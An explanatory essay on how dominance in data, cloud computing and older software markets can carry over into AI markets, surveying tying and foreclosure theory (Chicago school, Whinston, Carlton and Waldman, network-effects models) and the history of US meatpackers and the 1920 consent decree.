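# How control of data and computing power carries over into new markets and into control of AI

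## What it means for market power to carry over

Companies that are strong in one market often use that strength to enter another. Microsoft moved from operating systems into web browsers in the 1990s, and Google moved from search into phone software and, later, driverless cars. Economists and competition lawyers call it leverage when a firm uses its dominance in a core market to gain power in a second market. Leverage may not increase the firm's profit, because a monopolist can sometimes collect all the available profit through the price of its core product alone.

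The same pattern now appears in artificial intelligence. Several of the companies that build advanced AI acquired their user data, data centres and cash in older businesses such as advertising, online retail and office software. How much those older positions help them in AI depends on what they hold and how they use it.

### Market power and the word "monopoly"

Market power is the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, the competitive level without losing most customers. The competitive level is roughly what buyers would get if several sellers had to compete for their business. The ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, describes market power as a business's ability to insulate itself from competition, and cautions that a large market share does not always bring it. If new sellers can enter easily, even a firm with nearly all the sales cannot overcharge for long. Market power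 therefore depends on barriers to entry as well as market share. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's ban on abuse of dominance, list many such barriers. These include economies of scale, privileged access to inputs, customer inertia, enough capital to buy up competitors, and data that nobody else can collect.

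A monopoly is a market with a single seller, and few of the companies in this debate are monopolists in that sense. People still use the word partly because the law uses it loosely too. American courts look for "monopoly power", which does not require a literal monopoly. The US Department of Justice has described the difference between ordinary market power and monopoly power as largely a matter of degree, though monopoly power must also last. European law uses the term "dominance", which means that a firm can act to an appreciable extent without regard to its competitors and customers. The European Commission treats market power as a matter of degree but dominance as a yes-or-no finding. A market share of 50% or more, held over a long period, is normally enough evidence of dominance, which is generally unlikely below 40%.

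People who talk loosely of monopoly also often fail to make clear which market they mean. Google was dominant in general search when it promoted its own comparison-shopping service, but it was a newcomer to comparison shopping, where other firms already operated. In AI, people sometimes say "monopoly" when they mean that a handful of companies make the leading models. That is an oligopoly, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, uses that term for the model market. Dates matter too, because in fast-growing markets with short product cycles, a high share may not last long enough to indicate much market power.

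### The stages of AI supply

An AI product reaches its user through a chain of suppliers. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, divides this chain into five layers. The OECD uses nearly the same division and lists, for each layer, ways a strong position could harm competition in that layer or a neighbouring one.

| Stage | What firms supply | How a position could carry over, according to the OECD |
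|---|---|---|
| Chips | Specialised processors and fast memory | Better access for large or integrated buyers |
| Cloud | Data centres, and computing power for rent | Bundling, preferential prices, cutting off rivals that depend on the cloud |
| Data | Text, images, audio and video for training, and tools to handle them | Exclusive access to high-quality or private datasets |
| Foundation models | Large models, trained on broad data and usable for many tasks | Selective access to the best models, integration with cloud or applications |
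| Applications | Products for end users, such as chatbots | Default settings, exclusive deals, bundling with existing products |

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models, so it covers the first two rows. The frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given date. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These let newcomers build applications without training a model from scratch.

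A stage is broader than a market. The chip stage, for instance, includes design, manufacturing, memory, and the machines that make chips. A firm can be indispensable in one of these markets and absent from the others, as with ASML, which makes the machines, and TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design.

Vertical integration means that one firm operates at several stages. Frost and colleagues give two economic reasons for it. Every stage needs a large upfront investment, after which the cost per unit falls as output grows, which favours big firms. Costs can also fall when one firm works at several stages whose products complement each other, which favours vertically integrated firms. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, add a dynamic element that they call a "cloud-model-data loop". A firm with plenty of computing power and private data can make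 a better model, and people's use of that model yields more data for training the next one. This is a version of the data feedback loop, in which data from users improves the product and so attracts more users. They caution that the effect varies by application and that extra data may improve the model less and less.

### Data and compute as assets

Data and compute appear together in most accounts of AI competition, but they work very differently when a firm tries to carry them into a new market.

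Data is what economists call nonrival: one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast it with ordinary capital. Each worker needs a separate desk and computer, and each warehouse needs its own forklifts. But any number of engineers can train software on the same record of 10,000 cars driving 10,000 miles. Their simplest model puts this in a formula for the output of one firm, say a maker of self-driving cars:

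Y = D^η × L

Here Y is output, D is the firm's data, L is its labour, and η (eta) measures how important data is. If the firm doubles its labour but not its data, output doubles, because the new workers use the same data as the old ones. If it doubles both, output more than doubles. With η at 0.1, for example, output rises by a factor of about 2.14.

A firm entering a second market can give its existing data to a new team at almost no cost, and the old product loses nothing. It can also keep the data from everyone else by encrypting it and controlling who sees it. Jones and Tonetti expect firms to do this when they fear that sharing would help a competitor displace them. The formula assumes that D helps to produce Y, so it doesn't show whether data from one business is useful in another. A large archive of holiday photographs, for example, may do little to improve tax software.

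An hour of a chip's time spent training one model can't be used for any other job, so a cloud company that trains its own model gives up the rent an outside customer would have paid for the same chips. But compute is more general than data. The same chips can train a language model one month and a model for robots the next.

Computing power also has to be replaced, and sources disagree on how soon. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, estimates that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years. Heat and electrical stress wear them out, and a new generation that runs models four or five times faster can make an older chip uneconomic while it still works. Yet owners spread the cost of their chips over five or six years in their accounts. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, defends this practice by saying that it has found customers for processors whose earlier contracts had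 ended, but Amazon has cut its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). One research firm considers the worry about chip lifetimes overstated (Fortune, 2025).

Even six years is short for infrastructure. Steel mills and rail tracks lost their value over 40 to 45 years, according to a comparison in Fortune (2026). A lead in compute therefore fades unless the leader keeps paying for new chips, and challengers face the same expense. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, Kshirsagar notes, buyers could get the fibre-optic cable of bankrupt companies cheaply and use it for decades. Three-year-old AI chips bought in the same way would give a newcomer a much weaker start against rivals with current ones. Data ages too, but a firm collects new data as a by-product of serving its customers, whereas it has to pay for every new chip.

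### Four routes into a second market

The most direct way for a firm to carry its position into a new market is to reuse an asset. Gambacorta and Shreeti give the example of Meta and Microsoft, which train AI models on data from Facebook and LinkedIn. Economists call the gains from using data in more than one product, or from combining different kinds of data, economies of scope in data.

Tying, bundling and default placement let a firm offer a new product to people who already use its core product, so the new product may spread without any technical edge. A firm ties two products when it sells one only together with the other, and it bundles them when it sells them as a package, sometimes for less than the separate prices. A default is a preset choice that users can change but often leave alone. *Big techs' AI empire*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, describes how Microsoft has placed its Copilot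 assistant across its applications and Google has put its Gemini model into search.

A firm can also control an input that its rivals need. If it uses that control to cut them off, wholly or partly, from customers or supplies, economists call this foreclosure. Outright refusal to supply is the extreme case, but the European Commission also counts delay and supply on terms that are not commercially viable. A cloud company with its own AI model could make a competing developer wait months for chips while giving its own engineers immediate access. This tactic works only if the competitor can't get chips elsewhere.

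The remaining route is to spend profits from the core market on entering a new one. A search company could give away an AI assistant for years and cover the losses with advertising revenue. Kshirsagar thinks chip accounting makes this easier. If a company spreads the cost of a $30,000 chip over six years instead of three, it reports $5,000 a year in costs instead of $10,000. This makes low prices look sustainable during the years when business customers choose their suppliers. Once those customers have built their systems around one supplier, they may stay even after prices rise. But the accounting schedule doesn't produce cash, so the company still needs money from earnings, lenders or shareholders to pay for the chips when it buys them. A start-up with generous investors can also sell at a loss, so having money to spend is a less distinctive advantage than having data nobody else has.

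### Entry, market share and exclusion

When a large company enters a market, we learn that it now makes the product, but little about what will happen there. Frost and colleagues count a firm as active in a layer even if it builds there only for its own use, so a company that designs chips for its own data centres appears in the chip layer even if it has sold none. Their map is a good guide to how widely the largest companies have spread, but it was not meant to measure their share of each layer.

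Winning a large share of the second market is a bigger achievement, but competitors may still do well, especially if the whole market is growing. Excluding them is different, and it can happen without any of them closing down. The European Commission counts rivals as excluded if they stay small, lose the means or incentive to compete hard, or never enter because barriers have risen. Exclusion can benefit the dominant firm even when the second market is worth little in itself, if it keeps a product there from growing into a challenger in the core market.

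These outcomes require different evidence. A product launch proves entry, and sales figures over several years show market share. To show exclusion, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the firm had behaved differently, which nobody can observe. The departure of competitors is not enough to prove exclusion, since some firms fail because their products are worse or more expensive, and EU law allows that.

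The Commission calls success of this kind "competition on the merits", in which customers get lower prices, better quality or a wider choice. Regulators worry about exclusion, in which something other than performance keeps rivals back. A single act can both benefit customers and exclude rivals. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) acknowledges that a company that supplies the cloud, the AI model and the office software can save its customers work and give them a coherent service. But a customer that has fitted its data, security procedures and staff skills to that supplier will find it expensive to leave.

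*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses a mathematical model to study a similar trade-off. A company that develops an AI model merges with a company that adapts such models for use in products. The merged firm no longer charges itself a licence fee, so it has more reason to invest in adapting the model well. In the main version of the analysis, it must also use its own model, even when a newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how well the newcomer's model suits the job. Pricing below cost creates the same kind of trade-off over time. Customers benefit while prices are low but lose later if competitors have gone and prices rise.

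A product's popularity does not always show that people chose it because it was better. In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's conduct with Android, its phone software. The court held that once a firm's conduct has distorted users' behaviour, it may be impossible to tell whether they chose a product out of bias or for its quality. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, complains that the Commission's guidelines still leave it considerable room to decide when vigorous competition has become unlawful exclusion. He has a point, since when the evidence cannot separate bias from quality, the outcome may depend on which side has to prove what.

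## When a monopolist gains from entering a second market

For several decades, economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago argued that a monopolist usually has nothing to gain from shutting rivals out of a second market. Later economists have mostly replied by looking for the conditions under which this argument fails.

### The one-monopoly-profit argument

Suppose only one firm makes product A, which costs nothing to make, and buyers use A together with another product, B. They value the pair at 100. Many competing sellers supply B at its cost of 20. A buyer who spends 20 on B will pay up to 80 for A, so the monopolist charges 80.

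Now suppose the monopolist refuses to sell A unless the buyer also takes B from it. It can charge 100 for the pair but has to spend 20 on making B, so it keeps 80, the same as before it took over the market for B. If it raises the price of B to 50, it has to cut the price of A to 50, because nobody will pay more than 100 for the two together.

Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, traces this reasoning to the teaching of Aaron Director at Chicago and to later writers such as Richard Posner and Robert Bork. Posner's example was a computer monopolist whose customers also needed punch cards. A customer will pay $1 for a computation that takes one second of machine time and ten cards. If cards cost 1 cent each on the open market, the monopolist can charge 90 cents for the machine time. If it makes customers buy its own cards at 10 cents each, the whole dollar goes to the cards,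 and the monopolist has to give the machine time away.

Elhauge (2009) explains in *Tying, Bundled Discounts, and the Death of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory* that the monopolist even has a reason to welcome competition in B. If more efficient sellers brought the price of B down from 20 to 15, the monopolist could raise the price of A from 80 to 85. The Chicago writers concluded that firms tie products for other reasons, such as saving costs, protecting their reputation or charging some customers more than others. Bork thought the leverage theory had been "thoroughly and repeatedly demolished".

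Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, lists five assumptions that the argument needs.

| Assumption | What the monopolist can do if it is false |
|---|---|
| Buyers all use the same amount of B with A | Charge heavy users more, as a printer maker can by tying ink to its printers |
| Buyers who value A highly also value B highly | Collect more from buyers with opposite tastes by selling a package |
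| Buyers all take a fixed amount of A | Make each buyer overpay for B in return for access to many units of A |
| Tying cannot weaken competition in B | Weaken its rivals there and raise the price of B |
| Tying cannot weaken competition in A | Strengthen or prolong its power over A |

The top three rows describe ways to earn more without harming any rival. Elhauge imagines 201 buyers who each value products A and B at 200 in total but split that sum differently, from 200 for A and nothing for B to nothing for A and 200 for B. Neither product costs anything to make. A firm that sells them separately does best by charging 100 for each, which sells 101 of each and earns 20,200. If it sells them only as a package, at 200, all 201 buyers take it and the firm earns 40,200. Buyer surplus, the difference between what buyers think a product is worth and what they pay, falls from 10,100 to zero. But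 the firm in this example already had power over both products, so it has not extended its power into a new market. The bottom two rows matter most for that kind of leverage.

Elhauge concludes that the one-monopoly-profit result is the exception rather than the rule. This is logically fair because all five assumptions are restrictive, but it doesn't establish how often real firms profit from a tie. The result also requires that the monopolist be able to collect its full profit through the price of A, which may not be possible if, for instance, a regulator caps that price.

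### Driving a rival out of the second market

Whinston's 1990 article dropped the assumption that competition in B is fixed. Garcés, in *An Introduction to Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion by M.D. Whinston*, describes it as the first formal mathematical demonstration that a firm could use tying to foreclose competition.

In the Chicago examples, B comes from many sellers who can make any quantity at the same unit cost, so losing customers doesn't put them out of business. Whinston assumed instead that B has only a few sellers and that each has fixed costs, which it must pay to be in the market, however little it sells. If a rival loses enough sales, it can no longer cover those costs and leaves.

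His simplest case concerns products that people can use separately. In an illustrative example, every buyer values A at 30, and A costs nothing to make. Every buyer also values B at 40, whoever makes it. The monopolist can make B for 25, while its single rival can make it for 20 but also has fixed costs equal to 3 per buyer.

If the monopolist sells the two products separately, it charges 30 for A. The rival takes all the sales of B at a price of about 25, which the monopolist can't undercut without a loss. The rival earns 5 per buyer, or 2 after its fixed costs.

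Then the monopolist commits to selling A only in a package with its own B. Whenever it loses a customer to the rival, it now loses the profit on A as well, so it has a reason to price much more aggressively. Whinston calls this effect "strategic foreclosure". Suppose the rival responds by selling B at its cost of 20, which leaves a buyer 20 better off. The package is worth 70 to that buyer, so the monopolist can still win the sale with a price just under 50. The rival sells nothing and leaves. The monopolist can then charge 70 for the package. It spends 25 on making B and keeps 45 per buyer, compared with 30 before the tie.

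If the rival stays despite its losses, the monopolist must keep the price at about 50 and earns only 25 per buyer, less than it earned by selling A alone. In this version of the model, the tie is therefore profitable only if the rival leaves. Commitment matters because a monopolist that could easily return to separate sales would want to do so while the rival remained, which would give the rival less reason to leave. Whinston shows that in this setting a tie without commitment has no effect. Everyone buys A anyway, so buyers treat the extra charge for the package as the price of B and compare it with the rival's price as usual.

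A firm can commit itself to a tie through the design of its products. IBM's critics accused it of building more memory into its central processors to stop other manufacturers from selling memory to its customers. Kodak faced a similar accusation over a new film and camera format that didn't work with other companies' products. In many other court cases, the tie was only a sales policy. For example, the publisher of the only morning newspaper in New Orleans sold advertisements in it only together with advertisements in its evening paper, which had a competitor. The publisher could have dropped this policy at any time.

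Tying can also help the rival, because a package that includes A is harder to sell if many buyers of B think A is worth less than it costs to make. Tying becomes more attractive if the rival has to reach a certain profit early on to keep its financing. The monopolist may then accept lower profits for a while to make the rival's failure more likely.

Whinston found that the Chicago argument holds in one important case, when people use A and B in fixed proportions and nobody can use B without A. The monopolist can then profit from a rival's better version of B by charging more for A, so it has no reason to drive the rival out. Whinston gives two exceptions. An inferior substitute for A may limit what the monopolist can charge. Or some people may buy B by itself, for example as a spare part for a system they already own, and the monopolist earns nothing from those sales unless it makes them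 itself.

### Protecting the core market

A monopolist may also tie to protect its core market. Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, study a firm that has its core market to itself today but could face a challenger later. The likely challenger already makes a complementary product, which people use together with the core product.

The two economists summarise the mechanism in a later article, *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales* (2005). In the first of two periods, the rival can sell only the complementary product. In the second, it can also enter the core market. It must pay to enter each market. Suppose, for illustration, that each entry costs 10 and that the rival would earn 6 from the complementary product in the first period and 18 from both products in the second. Its earnings of 24 exceed its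 costs of 20, so it enters both markets. If the monopolist ties, the rival loses its first-period earnings of 6. The remaining 18 doesn't cover the costs of 20, so the rival never enters either market.

The monopolist may lose money on such a tie at first, because it can no longer charge more for its core product when customers use it with the rival's better complementary product. But it keeps its monopoly in the second period. Carlton and Waldman also show that network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, can have the same effect as entry costs. In some cases the monopolist can get the same result without a formal tie, by pricing the complementary product close to zero and raising the price of the core product.

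Carlton and Waldman think this explains why Microsoft built its web browser into Windows, since a successful rival browser might have developed into a substitute for the operating system. In *Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets* (2005), they acknowledge that most application programs pose no such threat to Windows, and they offer another reason for tying them. Customers who buy a program today will often buy an upgrade later. If a rival sells them the original program, it is also well placed to sell them the upgrade, and the monopolist can't collect that future profit through today's price of the core product. Tying ensures that the monopolist sells both. Leasing the core product would be a simpler solution, because the monopolist could raise the rent when the upgrade came out. But if customers also find it costly to switch from one program to another, tying can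 be profitable even for a firm that leases.

*Tying in Evolving Industries, When Future Entry Cannot be Deterred* (Fumagalli and Motta, 2019) shows that a monopolist may want to exclude the maker of a complementary product even if a new competitor is certain to enter the monopolist's core market. As the only remaining supplier of the complementary product, the monopolist can charge more for it and so take part of the gains that the newcomer brings.

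Fumagalli and Motta illustrate this with Genzyme, which at the time made the only drug for Gaucher disease, a rare metabolic disorder. Genzyme at first relied on an independent company to deliver the drug to British patients and care for them at home. Later it set up its own home-care service, and it charged the National Health Service the same price for the drug and the care together as it charged the independent company for the drug alone. In 2003 the UK's Office of Fair Trading found this was an abuse and argued that it would also make it harder for new drugs to enter the market. An appeal tribunal thought the effect on new drugs was probably smaller. Fumagalli and Motta think Genzyme had a reason to exclude the home-care company either way, but they don't claim to know whether its conduct held back new drugs.

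### Winning the second market while the rival stays

Choi, Jeon and Whinston (2025), in *Tying with Network Effects*, describe a kind of leverage that needs neither a commitment nor the rival's exit. It works because a monopolist seldom collects everything its customers would pay, so those who value the core product most would still buy it on somewhat worse terms.

Their basic example has two buyers and two unrelated products. The monopolist is the only seller of A. One buyer values A at 19 and the other at 10. In market B the monopolist sells B1, which is worth 1 to a buyer on its own, and a rival sells B2, which is better and is worth 3. Either version is worth 4 more to each buyer if the other buyer uses it too. Nothing costs anything to make. (The algebra is the economists', and these numbers satisfy their conditions.)

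If the monopolist sells A separately, it charges 10. Both buyers take it at that price and the monopolist earns 20, whereas at 19 it would sell only one. The high-value buyer keeps a surplus of 9. In market B the rival charges 2 for B2, which gives each buyer 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. B1 would give them the same if both took it for free. The economists assume that buyers choose the better product when the two are equally attractive, so both buy B2.

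The monopolist now stops selling A by itself and offers a package of A and B1 for 12, on the condition that whoever buys it does not use B2. The rival cuts its price to zero. The high-value buyer considers the worst case, in which the other buyer chooses B2:

- The package gives this buyer 19 + 1 − 12 = 8.
- B2 gives this buyer 3 + 4 − 0 = 7.

So the high-value buyer takes the package whatever the other one does. The low-value buyer can work this out, and knows that anyone who chooses B2 will be using it alone:

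- The package gives this buyer 10 + 1 + 4 − 12 = 3.
- B2 gives this buyer 3 + 0 − 0 = 3.

At a price of 12, the low-value buyer is indifferent about buying the package, and a slightly lower price would persuade them to buy it. Both buyers then choose the package, so the worse version of B wins the market.

| | Sold separately | Tied |
|---|---|---|
| High-value buyer's surplus | 14 | 12 |
| Low-value buyer's surplus | 5 | 3 |
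| Monopolist's profit | 20 | 24 |
| Rival's profit | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 39 |

The monopolist gains 4, the rival loses 4 and the two buyers together lose 4. The total falls by 4 because both buyers now use a product worth 2 less to each.

The monopolist could not have done this by cutting the price of B1 alone. With B2 selling at 2, it would have to pay one buyer slightly more than 4 to take B1 regardless of what the other did, and it could then charge the other buyer at most 4. Tying is cheaper because the high-value buyer's surplus on A replaces that payment. Choi and colleagues compare this buyer to an installed base, a group of existing users who make a product more attractive to everyone else.

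The example depends on three conditions. First, some buyers must have surplus left over from A. If both valued A at 10, neither would take the package while the other was free to choose B2. Second, the network benefit must be larger than the quality gap between the two versions of B. Third, enough buyers must use only one version. B2 keeps any customers who can use both at no cost, and the monopolist's advantage shrinks as their share grows, disappearing when everyone can use both. Fumagalli and Motta likewise find that exclusion becomes less likely as more people use both products. But if many buyers use both, the rival may prefer to keep its price up and serve only them, and this softer competition can leave the monopolist better off than if nobody used both.

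The monopolist can also win without any leftover surplus in A if the tie itself leads people to expect that everyone will use B1. But if people already expected B1 to win, the monopolist would have no need to tie.

In the two-buyer example, the tie only causes harm overall because both buyers already had A. Choi and colleagues find that a tie can be either harmful or beneficial overall when the monopoly price would keep some people from buying A. The monopolist then wants to sell the package more widely, since each additional user makes B1 more valuable to the others. The benefit to people who now get A can outweigh the loss in market B. They think harm is more likely when a company gives its core product away and earns its money from advertising. Everyone who wants such a product probably has it already, so the tie would add few new users.

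Whinston also found the effect on total welfare uncertain, partly because a rival that exits no longer incurs fixed costs. Economists and lawyers draw different lessons from this uncertainty. Carlton and Waldman want courts to be very cautious about intervening, since neither judges nor economists can reliably measure the harms and benefits. Elhauge would generally require a firm with market power to prove that the benefits of its tie offset the harm.

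### Which conditions AI services meet

How well these models fit AI depends on the product and on how people use it. If a company that dominates office software includes its own AI assistant in the package, the condition about leftover surplus probably holds. Choi and colleagues point out that Microsoft sells its office software in a limited number of plans, so the customers who value it most pay less than they would be willing to. Many of them would keep buying it if an assistant were added and the price rose a little.

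The assumption of network effects fits AI much less well. A person who drafts a letter with a chatbot gains almost nothing when a neighbour uses the same one. If the network benefit in the two-buyer example were zero, the low-value buyer would pay at most 10 for the package when B2 is priced at 2, and at most 8 once the rival had cut its price to zero. The monopolist could then never earn more than the 20 it earned without the tie. Choi and colleagues confirm that without network effects their model gives Whinston's earlier result, in which tying is unprofitable unless the rival leaves the market.

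Data might partly substitute for network effects. Choi and colleagues treat internet search as a market with network effects because an engine gives better results when it receives more queries. A data feedback loop could work similarly for AI models, but users would benefit only after the developer used the data to improve the product. Network effects could also be stronger in a shared workspace, where an assistant is more useful if colleagues' assistants can work on the same files. These mechanisms differ from those in data-based envelopment models, in which the entrant gains from combining data across markets.

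Individuals can easily use two chatbots, which weakens this kind of leverage. Businesses vary more, because leaving a supplier can be expensive for them. In workplace messaging, Choi and colleagues expect large companies with their own IT departments to have little trouble using two products at once. If the same holds for AI assistants, small businesses would be easier to lock in than large ones.

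Whinston's conditions fit the makers of AI models better in some respects. Training an advanced model is a large fixed cost that a developer has to pay again for each new generation, so it can save money by dropping out. Some parts of the market also have few rivals. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) counts three major companies, as of April 2026, that sell businesses access to models through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software use the model. Developers that depend on investors resemble the rival in Whinston's model that must meet an early financial target.

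A tie seems less likely to force such rivals out. They can sell to customers who don't use the dominant company's software, or offer a chatbot on their own website. Open-weight models are even harder to remove, because people can keep running them if the developer goes bankrupt, although they may not get a successor model. The dominant company's commitment to the tie is also doubtful in many cases, because the company can often take an assistant out of a package by changing its price list, the way Microsoft separated its Teams messaging product from its office software. An assistant built deeply into an operating system comes closer to the commitment Whinston had in mind.

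Whether people can do without A matters for cloud computing and AI models, because a developer can't run its model without compute. If a single company owned all the compute, it could profit from other developers' better models by charging them more, and Whinston's analysis suggests it would have little reason to exclude them. When several cloud companies compete, none can collect the whole gain this way, so one may again have a motive to exclude developers, but those developers can also use another cloud company. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that models that appear to compete may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier, so developers may have less choice than it seems. Similar reasoning applies when an AI developer considers cutting off rivals that build applications on its model, since Whinston compares refusing to supply a competitor with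 tying complementary goods.

Carlton and Waldman's theory may be the closest match for the large software and search companies. A chatbot that answers questions can take traffic from a search engine, and an assistant that writes documents and does calculations could eventually reduce the need for office programs. The owner of the older product therefore has a reason to put its own assistant in front of customers early, even if the assistant earns little. Most AI services are subscriptions, which work much like leases, so the prospect of selling upgrades would not by itself justify a tie. Switching costs strengthen the reason for one, because a customer who has spent a year fitting an assistant into daily work is harder for a rival to win over. But in Carlton and Waldman's model, the tie works because the rival needs the monopolist's core product to make its first sales. A chatbot that people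 can open in any browser reaches its first customers without the search engine or the office software, so a tie to either would take away only some of its early revenue.

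## Meatpackers, railroads and the telephone company

Companies used the infrastructure of one trade to enter others long before software bundling. In the United States, meatpackers sold groceries from their refrigerated rail cars, railroads mined the coal they carried, and the telephone company made its own equipment and for a time ran a radio station. The government tried to restrain all of them, with mixed results.

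### The packers' cars and branch houses

A packer who slaughtered cattle in Chicago and sold the beef in New York needed cold transport and a cold warehouse there. The largest packers built both. In 1884 Armour owned the only two branch houses, which were refrigerated wholesale depots with their own salesmen. By 1917 Armour, Swift, Morris, Wilson and Cudahy had 1,120 between them, according to *Public Policy Toward "The Greatest Trust in the World"* (Aduddell and Cain, 1981). These five companies also owned 92% of the refrigerator cars that carried meat.

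Towns too small for a branch house got their meat from "peddler cars". A packer's employees loaded each car in the order of its stops, and railway workers unloaded the orders at each station. Only the packer could use the car. Figures in Part IV of the report on the meat industry by the Federal Trade Commission (1920), the US competition agency, show why a packer would want to put groceries in with the beef. In the region around Chicago, a packer had to pay at least the freight on 20,000 pounds of beef for each car. The freight on the goods in one car in July 1916 came to only $36.50, but the minimum was $42, so the packer paid a penalty of $5.50. It could have added canned fruit with freight of $5.50 at no extra charge. Swift and its subsidiaries paid such penalties on about 40% of their peddler cars in this region during three months of 1916.

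The same was true of branch houses and salesmen, which a packer had to pay for whether or not they were busy. The president of Morris said openly that the company could carry additional lines very cheaply because it was already paying the fixed costs of its branch houses.

The Federal Trade Commission saw the packers expanding in three directions. One was into substitutes for meat and animal fat, such as canned fish, poultry, cheese and vegetable oils. The agency thought this expansion mattered most to the public, since control of the meat supply is worth less if people can easily eat salmon instead. The packers' motive here was defensive, like the one Carlton and Waldman describe, but the threat came from substitutes rather than from makers of complementary products.

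The packers also sold more kinds of goods to their existing customers. A salesman who visited soda fountains with beef extract and bouillon cubes could take orders for fruit syrups on the same trip. The packers also began selling goods they had first made or bought for their own use, such as salt, ice and spices. The agency considered this group the least important.

By 1918 the packers had large shares of some of these markets and small shares of others.

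| Food | Packers' share | Did the 1920 decree ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed poultry shipped in the US, 1918 | 49.5% (four packers) | No |
| Eggs shipped in the US, 1918 | 33% (four packers) | No |
| Factory-made cheese, 1918 | 49% (reported sales only) | No |
| Lard substitutes, first half of 1917 | 49.4% (all five) | No |
| Margarine, first half of 1917 | 51.1% (all five) | No |
| Canned asparagus, 1917 | 33% (Libby, a Swift concern) | Yes |
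| Canned pineapple, 1918 | 27% (Libby) | Yes |
| Canned salmon, worldwide, 1918 | 9.7% (Libby) | Yes |

These figures come from the Federal Trade Commission, which thought most of them were too low. Morris supplied no poultry or egg figures, and some packers traded under names that hid their ownership. Aduddell and Cain think the war had temporarily inflated the packers' position. They also checked the claim that Armour had become the world's largest rice dealer within a year. Armour sold about 30 million pounds, less than 2% of the American crop.

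Armour played down its grocery business by advertising that groceries were only 4.6% of its total business. That figure left out butter, cheese, eggs and poultry, which made up another 9% of its sales. Share of company sales was also the wrong measure, because a product can be a small part of a very large company's sales and still give it a large share of a small market.

### Whether the packers were cheaper

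Wholesale grocers complained that the packers were winning through privilege, and the packers replied that they were more efficient. To test this, the Federal Trade Commission compared the accounts of six Wilson branch houses for the six months to April 1919 with 1916 figures that Harvard's business school had collected from wholesale grocers. The branch houses spent 3.9 cents for every dollar of sales, and the grocers spent 9.5 cents. The branch houses also turned over their stock about 30 times a year, compared with fewer than six for the grocers.

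This is weak evidence about groceries, because fresh meat made up 44% of the six houses' sales, and canned goods and groceries only 4%. Fresh meat has to be sold quickly, so it costs little to store. Expenses were 2.9 cents per dollar at the branch where fresh meat was 65% of sales, compared with 5.5 cents at the branch where it was 8%. The accounts, which the agency had not audited, also left out advertising, the cost of buying the goods, the district managers' offices, and interest on stock before it reached the branch.

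Still, 5.5 cents is well below 9.5, and the agency conceded that packers might well spend less than grocers to make the same volume of sales, though it doubted that skill at selling groceries was the reason. The packers' canned goods travelled in fast meat cars that competitors could not use, and their banking connections let them borrow more cheaply than a local wholesaler. They could also choose the profitable lines. One southern grocer wrote that the packers' local branches had started selling flour and sugar but dropped both as soon as the wartime food authorities capped the profit margin.

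All six branch houses reported a loss. These losses meant little, because Wilson's head office set the prices its branches paid for most of their goods. But a Wilson executive told canners that the company had added groceries to absorb such losses. The agency objected that this argument could justify expanding forever, since another weak branch would always need new products to sell.

The agency feared that the packers would sell cheaply until the grocers were gone and then raise prices, but it did not show that this had happened. It reported finding no price reductions when packers entered new lines, which is hard to reconcile with the grocers' complaints about being undercut.

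### The 1920 decree

In February 1920 the five packers accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. They admitted no wrongdoing, the court made no findings of fact, and the government never had to prove its case at trial.

The 1920 decree in *United States vs. Swift and Company*, issued by the Supreme Court of the District of Columbia, gave the meatpackers two years to stop dealing in fish, vegetables, fruit, soft drinks, coffee, flour, sugar, rice, cereals and many other goods, including cigars, bricks and structural steel. They could not own shares in companies that sold these goods. They also had to give up their interests in public stockyards, the railroads that served the yards, livestock-market newspapers and most public cold stores.

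The packers also could not let anyone else use their branch houses or peddler cars for the banned goods. This kept groceries out of the network altogether, which protected the wholesalers but left the network's spare capacity unused. The government could instead have required the packers to carry other firms' groceries on fair terms.

The list omitted margarine and lard substitutes. It also omitted poultry, eggs, butter and cheese, although the government kept the right to sue over those four. The packers therefore stayed in most of the foods where their shares were largest. Aduddell and Cain describe the settlement as a bargain in which the packers left other foods and kept their dominance in meat.

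The packers spent decades trying to end or loosen the decree. They failed to overturn it in 1928 and to relax it in 1960, according to a later Supreme Court opinion reproduced by Justia. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Swift & Co* (1932), Justice Benjamin Cardozo rejected their request to sell groceries, partly because companies that had abused their size before might do it again. In 1975 a court let them trade in 33 of the banned products, such as cement and nails. The decree ended in November 1981, at the joint request of the Justice Department and a successor of Swift.

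### Trucks, direct buying and the return of concentration

By then the old packers no longer dominated the meat industry. Aduddell and Cain report in *A Strange Sense of Deja Vu* that the four largest firms' share of American cattle slaughter fell from 43.1% in 1940 to 19.3% in 1975, and that newer companies had displaced some of the old ones. They think the decree had little to do with this.

Their explanation starts with trucks, which let farmers send smaller loads, choose when to send them, and avoid the railroads' charges for feed and water. Before that, farmers had sent animals by rail to a few big stockyards, where packers bought them. Packers increasingly bought animals at the farm or at local auctions instead, so owning a stockyard no longer gave them much control. New firms such as Iowa Beef built plants close to the cattle, where labour was also cheaper. Trucks could deliver the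 meat too, which made a fleet of rail cars less valuable.

The government also made entry easier by grading beef. A supermarket could buy from an unfamiliar packer if an official grade certified the quality. *The Consent Decree in the Meatpacking Industry, 1920–1956* (Aduddell and Cain, 1981) reports that the old packers' branch houses fell from 1,120 to 543 over the period.

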